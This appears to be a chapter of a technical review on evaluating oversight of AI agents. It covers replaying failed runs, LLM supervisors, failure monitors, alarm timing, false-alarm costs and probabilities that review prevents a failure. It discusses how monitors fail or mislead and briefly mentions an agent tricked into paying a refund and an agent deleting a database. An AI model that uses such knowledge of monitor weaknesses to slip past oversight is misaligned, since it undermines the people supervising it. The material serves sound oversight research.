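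### Thirteen diagnosers with hindsight

In the first part of the experiment, the *autopsy*, 13 language models each read the complete record of every failed run. They were told that the run had failed but not why, and had to choose one step and a replacement for the agent's action at that step. Canale and Soulis removed or shortened any free text in the replacement so that the models couldn't use it to pass advice to the agent.

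xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 when it could reason for longer, and the other Claude models also ran below their top reasoning setting.

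One failed run had 44 steps, and the checker found that an email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine diagnosers replaced the email at step 43, and for each of them, four or five of the five continuations succeeded. Replaying the agent's own email at that step, as a placebo, led to one success in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Three of five succeeded with the agent's original refund, so Gemini's score was −60. The placebo probably did better at step 42 because the agent could then write a new email, while a replay from step 43 sent the same faulty email again.

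No model repaired five of the 62 failures in any continuation. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single replacement action can't correct.

### Preventing a failure without knowing it is coming

In the second part of the experiment, which is closer to human review, five models acted as live supervisors on 87 runs, the same 62 failures plus 25 successful runs. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action, and could allow or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. The net score is the average causal repair over all 87 runs, minus five points for each intervention.

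| Supervisor | Autopsy score, 62 failures | Live score, same failures | Failing runs interrupted | Succeeding runs interrupted | Net score, 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
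| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, but their interventions raised the chance of success by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They were better at detecting problems than at choosing when and how to correct them.

GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse as a live supervisor than as a diagnoser of the same failures, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23 points. Sol had fewer steps to choose from as a supervisor, but this doesn't explain the gap, because 90% of its diagnoses named a step where a supervisor could have acted. As a supervisor, Sol tended to act early and make the agent read another document or order. The agent could then repeat its mistake later, when Sol had no intervention left. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference, so it is unclear how common the gap is.

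The net scores depend on a test set in which 71% of runs fail. If only 16% failed, as in the unreviewed high-risk runs in the worked example's invented log, the same behaviour would give Gemini 3.8 Flash a net score of about +7 instead of +29. The successful runs were also unusually hard to turn into failures, because Canale and Soulis kept only those that succeeded in at least 80% of replays.

### What hindsight adds

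Like the diagnosers, an investigator who asks whether a reviewer would have caught a failure knows that the run failed and can read every later step, so the mistake is easier to find than it was at the time. Sol's autopsy score would have overestimated its live performance by nearly half.

Knowing the outcome also biases people's estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research going back to 1975 in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how likely it had been. Someone who knows that a command destroyed a company's database will tend to think the danger was obvious, and so overestimate the chance that a reviewer would have refused the command.

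A company can reduce this bias by giving reviewers the record only up to the checkpoint and mixing in runs that succeeded. Suppose it does this for the 800 unreviewed high-risk runs in the worked log, and replays each one both with the reviewer's answer and with the agent's own action. The following success rates are invented.

| Original result | Runs | Success with the reviewer's answer | Success with the agent's own action |
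|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 128 | 60% | 10% |
| Succeeded | 672 | 97% | 98% |

Review would prevent 128 × 0.50 = 64 failures and cause 672 × 0.01 ≈ 7. The net reduction is 57 failures in 800 runs, or 7.2 percentage points. Replaying only the failed runs would have given 8 points. Reweighting the log gave 9 points, but it assumed that chance decided which high-risk runs got a review. The replay estimate doesn't depend on that assumption.

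ReplayRCA can't supply real figures for such a table. All its overseers were language models, which read every pending action equally thoroughly. They could also replace an action with any other, whereas a human reviewer often just approves or refuses it. OpsWorld is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Small models produced all 62 failures, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone produced 41.

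### Searching for the step that mattered

Investigators often want to know which step caused a failure before they ask who could have stopped it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests this by changing one step at a time. The software can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier conversation, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward many times and measures how often the failure occurs.

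Resampling the action shows what an interruption alone could achieve, since the agent gets a second try but no advice. But this also resamples every later choice, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome. If a customer's message tricks an agent into paying a refund, this is usually the step where the agent decides to pay, before it issues the payment command. A reviewer who sees only the payment command may be too late to change the agent's plan but can still block the payment.

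Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time. In a run where both did, redrawing either step alone cuts the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, so each seems responsible for 70 percentage points. But redrawing both cuts it to 9%, a drop of 91 points rather than 140. Shah divides the 91 points using *Shapley values*, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be redrawn. Each step should get 45.5 points, and the software's estimates were 44 and 45.

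That test used an artificial model in which Shah had planted the causes. Shah reports no tests on real agent failures with known causes, and the demonstrations use simulated tools with no outside effects.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose up to three small corrections to each step of a failed run. It counts a step as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

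The researchers re-executed the programming runs, but for the two browsing benchmarks they used a language model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed. They checked 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark by hand and confirmed about 91% of those in web search and 86% of those in medical browsing. The model that wrote the corrections had the right answer for reference, which an overseer in live use would not have. Without that answer, the repair rate fell by 6 points in medical browsing and by 21 points in web search, where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9% of failures.

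CausalFlow also has no placebo, and it counts the best of many attempts, so chance successes are likely. If every continuation had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, a run with ten steps and three corrections per step would have a 96% chance of at least one apparent repair.

Many failures have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to look for an action after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. A gate that triggers review only before a data change would miss such failures, because the agent never attempts the change. ReplayRCA avoids this gap by also treating the agent's declaration that it has finished as an irreversible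 action.

### Checking the restored state

Copies restored from the same snapshot can agree with one another and still differ from the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a language model. They restored five copies of each snapshot, starting the random-number generator from the same seed as in the live run. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they diverged from the live run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed.

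The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so each restored copy began the stream again from the start, while the live run continued from partway through. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, every continuation matched the live run. Comparing the copies with each other could not have exposed this error, because they all shared it. The comparison has to include the live run, or a state rebuilt separately by repeating all the earlier actions.

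Checking only the final result would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call and the final grade never differed between the live and restored runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change how a language-model agent behaves.

They propose that every replay study publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between continuations from the restored state and a reference run. The kind of agreement needed depends on the claim. *Exact agreement* means the continuations match step by step when the chance events are the same. An investigator needs it to say how one particular run would have gone with the same luck. *Distributional agreement* means restored and live continuations have the same probability of each result, within a margin chosen in advance. This is enough for estimating an average such as causal repair, and the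 continuations can use fresh random numbers as long as these follow the same distribution.

Replays often can't match the original run exactly when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Even a setting that removes deliberate randomness doesn't guarantee a match. Gonuguntla used that setting to continue restored runs with the same model that had produced them. One model took a different action at some point in more than 90% of continuations, and another, served with a different compression method, did so in about half.

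It takes many runs to show that restored and live continuations have similar distributions of outcomes. If about half of the continuations succeed, an analyst needs roughly 1,700 restored and 1,700 live ones to have an 80% chance of showing that the success rates differ by less than five percentage points. After an incident there is only one live continuation, so a company has to test its restoration method in advance on runs it can repeat.

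### How strict the check should be

A check can also be so strict that it discards usable runs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, music and payments. With the recorded settings, 42 runs passed a check that compared printed text, database changes and test results. Also resetting the random-number generator before every step raised the number to 68.

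Most of the 26 extra runs had failed the first check only because printed text about login tokens differed. When that text was left out of the comparison, the gap between the two methods fell to four runs. The stricter check would also have left an unrepresentative sample, because only 4 of the 24 longest runs passed with the recorded settings. An analyst who kept only the passing runs would have learned little about long tasks.

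Two restored states can pass every check and still respond differently to an overseer, so the checks have to cover whatever the overseer's action depends on. In one case, Liu and Lu's two methods produced the same printed text, database and test result, but one version had issued 20 different login tokens during the run and the other had issued the same token each time. When Liu and Lu logged out the current token and tried the first one, it still worked in the version with 20 tokens but not in the other. An overseer who tried to stop an agent by cancelling its current token would have failed in the version with 20 tokens and succeeded in the other.

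### What nobody can restore

A replay can't include the people from the original run, because a customer who has already received one answer won't react to a different one as if it were the first. Researchers therefore use a language model to play the customer. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites evidence that such simulated users are too cooperative and make agents look more competent than they are. The choice of simulator can change other results too. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced one simulated customer with another, the AUROC of a failure detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

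Outside services change between the original run and the replay. In one case that Luan and colleagues studied, Wikipedia's interface answered the agent in the original run but rejected the replayed request for exceeding a limit. Up to the intervention, their system avoids this problem by giving the agent the recorded replies. It reproduced 81% of failures, compared with 68% for complete reruns. After the intervention, the agent may make a request with no recorded reply, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting a rule for such requests in advance. Timing causes similar problems for agents that click through ordinary screens. The experiments in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) allowed up to three attempts at each restoration because a slow window could put the replay out of sync.

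The agent may no longer exist in the same form, because companies update and withdraw hosted models. Canale and Soulis note that only models with downloadable weights can stay fixed. A replay with a newer model tests whether that model would recover, rather than whether the original would have. The placebo can help detect this problem, because a high success rate with the original action suggests that the new model no longer makes the old mistake.

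An engineer can't recall a sent email or a completed payment, and can restore deleted data only from a surviving copy. Replays of irreversible actions therefore have to run in an imitation of the real system, which includes only what its builders know about. To replay the PocketOS deletion, Crane's team would have needed a copy of the volume and a stand-in for Railway's interface. If they had built the stand-in before the incident, they would have let the token only add and remove domains, because they thought that was all it could do. The replayed command would then have failed harmlessly, with or without a reviewer.

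## Judging a monitor by what its alarms change

Replay is slow and some runs can't be restored, but a company can run a monitor over its whole log. In the earlier silent test on the invented log, the monitor flagged 213 of the 292 failures among unreviewed runs and 514 of the 8,708 successes. It flagged 73% of the failures, but its alarms may prevent far fewer. Suppose a third of the 213 alarms come after the irreversible action, leaving 142 in time, and a reviewer rescues half of those runs. That prevents 71 failures. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of the 514 flagged successes, that adds about 10 failures, so the net reduction is about 61 failures, or 21%.

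A monitor's accuracy doesn't determine how many alarms come too late, how many runs the response rescues or how many it spoils. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower an agent's success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often a restarted attempt succeeds. If half of all runs fail, and the monitor restarts 90% of those and 10% of the others, it restarts 50 out of every 100 runs, including five that would have succeeded. The agent loses those five successes if no restarted attempt succeeds, but if 80% succeed, it gains 40 and loses five. Vasudev and colleagues tested an accurate critic that caused such losses in practice.

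### The advantage of an intervention

Let h be everything that has happened in a run so far, and let Q(h) be the expected *utility* from that point, a score that counts both the result and the costs of reaching it. The *advantage* of an intervention is

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h).

Two runs can have the same risk of failure but very different advantages from intervening. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to an expert subtracts 0.05. In both runs, the agent has an 80% chance of failing if it continues, so continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the first run, the expert would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, an advantage of 1.35 over continuing. In the second, nobody can complete the task any more, so a handoff is worth −1.05 and the best choice is to quit. A monitor that reports a risk of 80% for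 both runs is correct, but its score can't show which run to hand off and which to quit.

### Training a monitor on the effect of stepping in

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used replay to measure both values in the formula for τ. They took runs of two small language models on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, restored them to a chosen step, and tried each option from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert planning program, or quit. They then trained simple controllers to choose among these options using 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number, the type of the last action and the agent's stated confidence. They measured *regret*, the average difference in utility between the best option and the one the controller chose.

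The controllers in the table differ in what they learned to predict. They used the same features, kind of prediction model and method for setting thresholds, except that the last one used two predictions instead of one. The second column of results comes from a separate set of runs, with decision points spread throughout each run.

| What the controller learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points throughout the run |
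|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the expert over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing over to the expert | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the value of a handoff instead of the risk of failure cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09 in the main test. Predicting only the handoff's advantage over continuing did slightly worse because that difference doesn't show when to quit. For example, the advantage is −0.05 both when continuing is worth −1 and a handoff −1.05, and when continuing is worth 0.9 and a handoff 0.85, but the right choice is to quit in the first case and continue in the second.

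At decision points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, and the two kinds of decision point were mixed together across the whole range of scores. Calibration can't separate them. It adjusts a monitor's scores so that, for example, 80% of the runs scored 0.8 fail, but it normally keeps the runs in the same order, so a threshold can only select the same groups of runs as before. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence, its average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret did not change.

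The expert in these tests was unusually capable. For a more realistic test, the team fixed the controllers in advance and ran them live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took over after each handoff.

| Rule | Success | Handed over | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Act on predicted failure | 37% | 48% | 27% | −0.15 |
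| Act on predicted effects of each option | 45% | 35% | 28% | +0.02 |

The controller that predicted the effects of each option succeeded more often than the one that predicted failure, and it used fewer handoffs. However, quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.01, almost as well as the best controller, because the scoring penalises failure heavily. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of better decisions to quit.

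Gains were much smaller elsewhere. Regret fell by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the confidence interval included zero. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention only asked the same model to check its work and answer again. When the researchers replaced that second answer with the correct one, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, so the weak intervention had probably limited what any monitor could achieve. The gain on HotpotQA barely changed, which suggests the failure score was already a fairly good guide there.

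A controller trained for one response to its alarms may not suit another. When the ALFWorld expert was cut off after two or three steps, predicting only the handoff's success or utility was no better than predicting failure. A company sending alarms to its own engineers would therefore need to know how runs turn out when those engineers respond. Collecting both outcomes from each decision point took about twice as long as collecting one, but in a test with four options, running only a quarter of the extra replays kept 92% of the improvement.

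### How early an alarm has to be

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how quickly a coding agent's chance of success falls during runs that fail. They took 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and restarted the agent about 331 times per run, from many points in each. The largest fall typically came 28% of the way through the run, usually before the agent had edited any code. The *point of no return*, after which the team could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%, came a median of six steps later.

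Four language models then read the complete records and marked the first mistake in each. Of their 162 labels, 43 came after the point of no return. At two thirds of the labelled steps that the team tested, the chance of success had not dropped. Restarting at the best measured point would raise the expected success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at a model's label would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The two newest models flagged 8 of 10 successful runs, so a restart rule based on their labels would discard many successful runs. Agreement with such labels may therefore be a poor way to grade a monitor.

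An alarm threshold that catches failures early usually also produces more false alarms. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) predicted failure from the internal activity of a robot-control model and compared the timing of each alarm with the point of no return in simulation. At a threshold of 0.5, alarms came in time for 88% of failures, but 64% of successful runs also triggered an alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 14% of successful runs and timely alarms to 33% of failures.

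Scores calculated from complete runs hide this problem. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a language model monitoring a web-research agent had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through the run and 0.81 at the end. Agents can also be late to recognise their own failures. In *BAGEN* (2026), when models had spent 60% of the budget on runs that would eventually exhaust it, they still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish.

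An early alarm still needs a response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems. Something detected the fault in a third of them, but the response never removed the faulty state.

### The recoverability horizon

Whether an alarm comes too late also depends on what the response can repair. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, define the *recoverability horizon* as the latest checkpoint from which the best available intervention still has a required chance of success. With a required chance of 50%, it is

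H = the latest t for which max Pr(success | s_t, a) ≥ 0.5,

where s_t is the state at checkpoint t and the maximum is over the available interventions a. There is no horizon if no checkpoint qualifies.

They estimated the horizon by restoring simulated robot runs at each checkpoint and trying two options. In the first, the robot's control model continued with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. In the second, the arm first followed a fixed routine: it froze, released its grip if necessary and pulled back. Of 66 failures by one model, 14 had a recoverable checkpoint with continuing alone, 33 with the routine and 34 with whichever option was better. The median horizon was step 44 of 220 with continuing and step 64 with the routine, so an alarm at step 50 might come too late for continuing to work but in time for the routine.

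Continuing from a restored state plays the same role as the placebo in the previous section. When the team removed the random disturbances, none of the 61 failures they could replay exactly succeeded by continuing, but the routine still worked from at least one checkpoint in 31 of them. The routine therefore helped this model more than continuing alone did. On a deliberately weakened version of the model, however, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43.

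A late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is bad, because some horizons come very early. In these tests, alarms at random times would also have missed the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures. A fair test compares the monitor's alarms with random alarms on the same runs.

### How many false alarms are affordable

Suppose an alarm stops the robot, resets the task and starts again. For a failing run, this saves the time the robot would have wasted before giving up. For a succeeding run, it costs a reset and another attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the *break-even false-alarm rate* f*, the share of successful runs a monitor can interrupt before it costs more than it saves:

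f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + c(t_fa − T_s) + C].

Ordinary logs can supply every input except the weight given to time relative to a reset, which the analyst has to choose. The table gives the inputs' values for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's arm has stopped moving.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| p, share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d, share of failures that set off an alarm | 0.879 |
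| T_f, length of those failures | 220 steps |
| t_d, time of the alarm in failures | step 133.0 |
| t_fa, time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| T_s, length that falsely interrupted runs would have had | 116.0 steps |
| c, cost of one step | 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103 resets |
| C, cost per completed task without the monitor | 0.2972 resets |

Stopping a failing run saves 87 steps, worth 0.0897 resets. The reset itself isn't an extra cost, because a failed run needs one anyway. A false alarm costs 1 − 0.0558 + 0.2972 = 1.2414 resets, nearly fourteen times as much. The break-even rate is therefore

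0.1590 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.2414 = 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the team had set its threshold to give about 5% on other runs. In 1,000 attempts, it would stop about 121 failures, saving 11 resets, but it would also interrupt about 63 successes, adding 78 resets. Overall, it added 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would reduce costs only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%. None of the monitors tested was shown to cost less than leaving the robot alone in the two main settings, yet standard measures of detection and timing favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons. Replacing the reset with the scripted routine made false alarms less costly and reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't establish a saving. The failure rate also matters, since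 one monitor did reduce costs on a weakened model that failed in 34% of attempts.

All the tests took place in simulation, and all 262 failures were timeouts, so stopping a run that would fail could save time but couldn't prevent damage. Adapting the formula to an agent that might destroy data means adding the damage an alarm prevents to the saving, and the damage from failures to C. If a failure did damage worth just one reset, far less than the loss of a production database, and every alarm came in time to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor would then be worth using.

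### Scores that reflect the task or the clock

A monitor can score well on old logs without detecting anything wrong in individual runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that assigns 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because every attempt has the same score.

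The same thing happened on about 80,000 coding runs, where a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945 over all runs and 0.500 within tasks. Published monitors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In the collections studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind an overall AUROC were between runs that differed in task or model, so the overall AUROC barely measures whether a monitor can pick out the bad attempts at one task.

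Within tasks, early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In one collection, it rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The signal was weaker for more capable agents. In replays with a limited computing budget, stopping runs early began to help only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies to saving computation and would be different for preventing a damaging deletion.

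*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) identifies the agent's ability as another misleading cue. It covers seven models' attempts at the same 500 software issues. The share of 16 other models that failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for monitors that read the run. Among runs on the same issue, the model's identity alone gave 0.72, while the monitors reached about 0.61. When the weaker of two models succeeded and the stronger failed, the monitors ranked the pair correctly only about 42% of the time, apparently because they had learned to recognise weak models more than failing runs.

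The cause of a failure determines which response will work. In an invented example from Shi and Assunção, half of all issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Out of 100 runs, 45 fail on hard issues and five on easy ones. A monitor that flags hard issues catches 45 of the 50 failures, but retrying those 45 would fix only four or five of them, the same number as retrying the five it missed.

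A company could still use difficulty to decide which tasks an engineer should supervise from the start, since a human may succeed where another attempt by the same agent would not. But the engineer can't use it to decide when to step in.

Run length can mislead in a similar way. In the *RESCUE* data, every failure lasted until the time limit, so counting checkpoints alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Limiting the comparison to early parts of each run lowered the stopped-arm monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), another robotics paper, found the same perfect score from length alone and recommends comparing only runs that are still active at the same step.

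The direction of the cue can also change between types of task. On the customer-service tasks that Naagarajan and Streif studied, transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74 for airline requests, where failing agents worked longer before giving up. For retail requests, the AUROC was 0.46 because failing runs were slightly shorter.

### The order of checks on old logs

The cheapest checks come first, and a monitor that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

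1. **Give the monitor only what was available at the time.** Set checkpoints by the number of steps taken, not as a fraction of the finished run. In one case that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, a checkpoint at "25% of the run" gave an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.57 at a fixed step that covered about as much of the run, because the final length had leaked into the test.

2. **Compare it with scores that ignore the run's content.** These include the task's past failure rate, the identity of the agent and the number of steps so far. If the log contains repeated attempts at the same task, calculate AUROC within tasks.

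3. **Discard alarms that come too late.** For an irreversible action, the deadline is the moment before it runs, minus the time a reviewer needs to respond. Compare the share of timely alarms with the share that random alarms would achieve.

4. **Calculate the break-even false-alarm rate.** Start with a perfect detector. If even that could afford fewer false alarms than any real monitor is likely to raise, the company needs a cheaper response before it needs a better monitor. Otherwise, compare the break-even rate with the monitor's actual rate on runs that nobody used to set its threshold.

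5. **Replay from the alarms.** Try both the planned response and the agent's own action, with the restoration and placebo checks described in the previous section. Include successful runs that set off an alarm.

6. **Check whether there is enough data for a verdict.** Jain and Vedam put confidence intervals around the success rates of continuing and restarting, and withhold a recommendation when the data don't settle which is better. In 130 past coding runs, none of their 103 comparisons gave a clear answer, and an apparent gain of 2.3 points from restarting came from a single failed attempt.

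A monitor that passes all six is ready for the randomised live trial of its alarms suggested earlier.

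## Judging a single incident

A randomised trial of a monitor's alarms shows how many failures they prevent across many runs. After an incident, people ask whether an alarm would have prevented the failure in that particular run. Average failure rates can't settle that question, even from a perfect trial, but they do limit the possible answers.

### The probability of prevention

For a run that failed without a review, the *probability of prevention* is the chance that it would have succeeded with one:

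PP = Pr(Y(1) = 0 | Y(0) = 1).

This is the recovery rate from the earlier sections, applied to one failure from a group of similar runs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls it the *probability of necessity* because it measures how likely it is that the absence of review was necessary for the failure.

In the invented example log, 16% of high-risk runs failed without a review and 7% failed with one. Assume no hidden confounder affected which of these runs got a review. Out of 100 such runs, let s be the number that would succeed without a review but fail with one. The two failure rates and s then determine how many runs would have each of the other combinations of outcomes.

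| | Fails with review | Succeeds with review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails without review** | 7 − s | 9 + s | 16 |
| **Succeeds without review** | s | 84 − s | 84 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The probability of prevention is (9 + s)/16. No cell can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 7, and review would have prevented between 9/16 = 56% and 16/16 = 100% of the failures. For any failure rates p₀ without review and p₁ with it, the same reasoning gives

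max(0, (p₀ − p₁)/p₀) ≤ PP ≤ min(1, (1 − p₁)/p₀).

Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, that their bounds on such probabilities are sharp. They also showed that the range can shrink to a single figure under *monotonicity*, which here means that review never spoils a run. In that case, s is 0 and the probability is 56%. The probability would reach 100% only if review spoiled 7 of the 84 runs that succeed alone, or 8.3%. A company that knows its disruption rate can calculate a single figure. If review spoils 1% of the runs that succeed alone, s is 0.84 and the probability of prevention is about 62%.

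Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. The lower bound on the probability that review would have prevented the failure exceeds 50% when the failure rate without review is more than twice the rate with it. In the worked log the ratio is 2.29, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.1, which corresponds to a lower bound between 41% and 68%. A ratio below two wouldn't show that review would probably have failed, because the upper bound could still be 100%.

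### Choosing the group

The answer also depends on which runs count as similar. Suppose half the high-risk runs in each column of the log involved deletions and the other half involved software installations, with these invented failure counts.

| Pending action | Failures without review | Failures with review | Probability of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 112 of 400 (28%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 79% to 100% |
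| Installation | 16 of 400 (4%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 0% to 100% |

Review would probably have prevented the incident if it was a deletion, but if it was an installation, the log gives no indication either way. Separating deletions from installations also raises the lower bound for all 128 unreviewed failures from 56% to 69%, because it shows that reviewers must have spoiled some installations, which the combined figures hid. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds of this kind from recorded facts about each case. More detail doesn't always help, though, since a group defined by everything known about an incident may contain only that incident.

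If reviewers chose runs for reasons missing from the log, a company can use Tian and Pearl's approach to combine the log with random reviews. Suppose 9% of randomly reviewed high-risk runs fail. If all 1,600 high-risk runs in the log had been reviewed, about 144 would then have failed. The reviewed runs account for 56 of those failures, so the other 88 would be among the 800 unreviewed runs. At most 88 of the 128 unreviewed runs that failed would therefore have failed even with review, so review would have prevented at least 40 of those failures, or 31%. If only 5% of randomly reviewed runs failed, review would have prevented at least 81%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by adding what the analyst knows about the causal structure as constraints.

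### Rerunning the same run with the same luck

The bounds so far use only how a run ended. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, also use what happened along the way. A *structural causal model* writes each step of a run as

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t),

where S is the state, A the action and U random noise, meaning everything the state and action leave open, such as whether a service times out. In a POMDP, the observations and the agent's choices have noise terms of their own. Once all the noise has fixed values, the policy alone determines the run. To find out what a different action would have led to, the analyst

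1. works out which values of the noise fit the logged run
2. changes the action or the policy
3. runs the model forward again with the inferred noise.

The new run, a *counterfactual trajectory*, matches the logged one until the actions differ. A fresh simulation draws new noise, so it shows what would happen in a similar run. Shah's replay software also draws new noise. Oberst and Sontag prove that, if the model is right, the counterfactual results averaged over all logged runs equal the new policy's expected result, so their method divides an average effect among individual runs.

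The division depends on the function f. Oberst and Sontag use the *Gumbel-max* model, in which the next state is the j with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j, with g_j = −log(−log u_j),

where p_j is the probability of state j and each u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. This reproduces the probabilities p_j exactly. For a different action, the analyst replaces p_j with that action's probabilities p′_j and keeps the g_j inferred from the run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same formula to both hidden states and observations when several agents act together, which could include an agent and its reviewer.

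Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i happened, outcome j could have happened instead only if the change of action made j more likely relative to i (p′_j/p_j > p′_i/p_i). With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the method gives 56% for the high-risk runs, the bottom of the range. This estimate is cautious, but it assumes that review never spoils a run that would have succeeded.

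### A case with three outcomes

Suppose that 100 runs of some kind would end as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 60 |
| Task unfinished | 20 | 30 |
| Data lost | 20 | 10 |

One run went ahead without a review and lost data. In the Gumbel-max model, the outcome that happens is the one with the largest log p_j + g_j, which is also the one with the smallest E_j/p_j, where E_j = −log u_j. E_j/p_j can therefore be treated as outcome j's finishing time in a race that decides which outcome happens.

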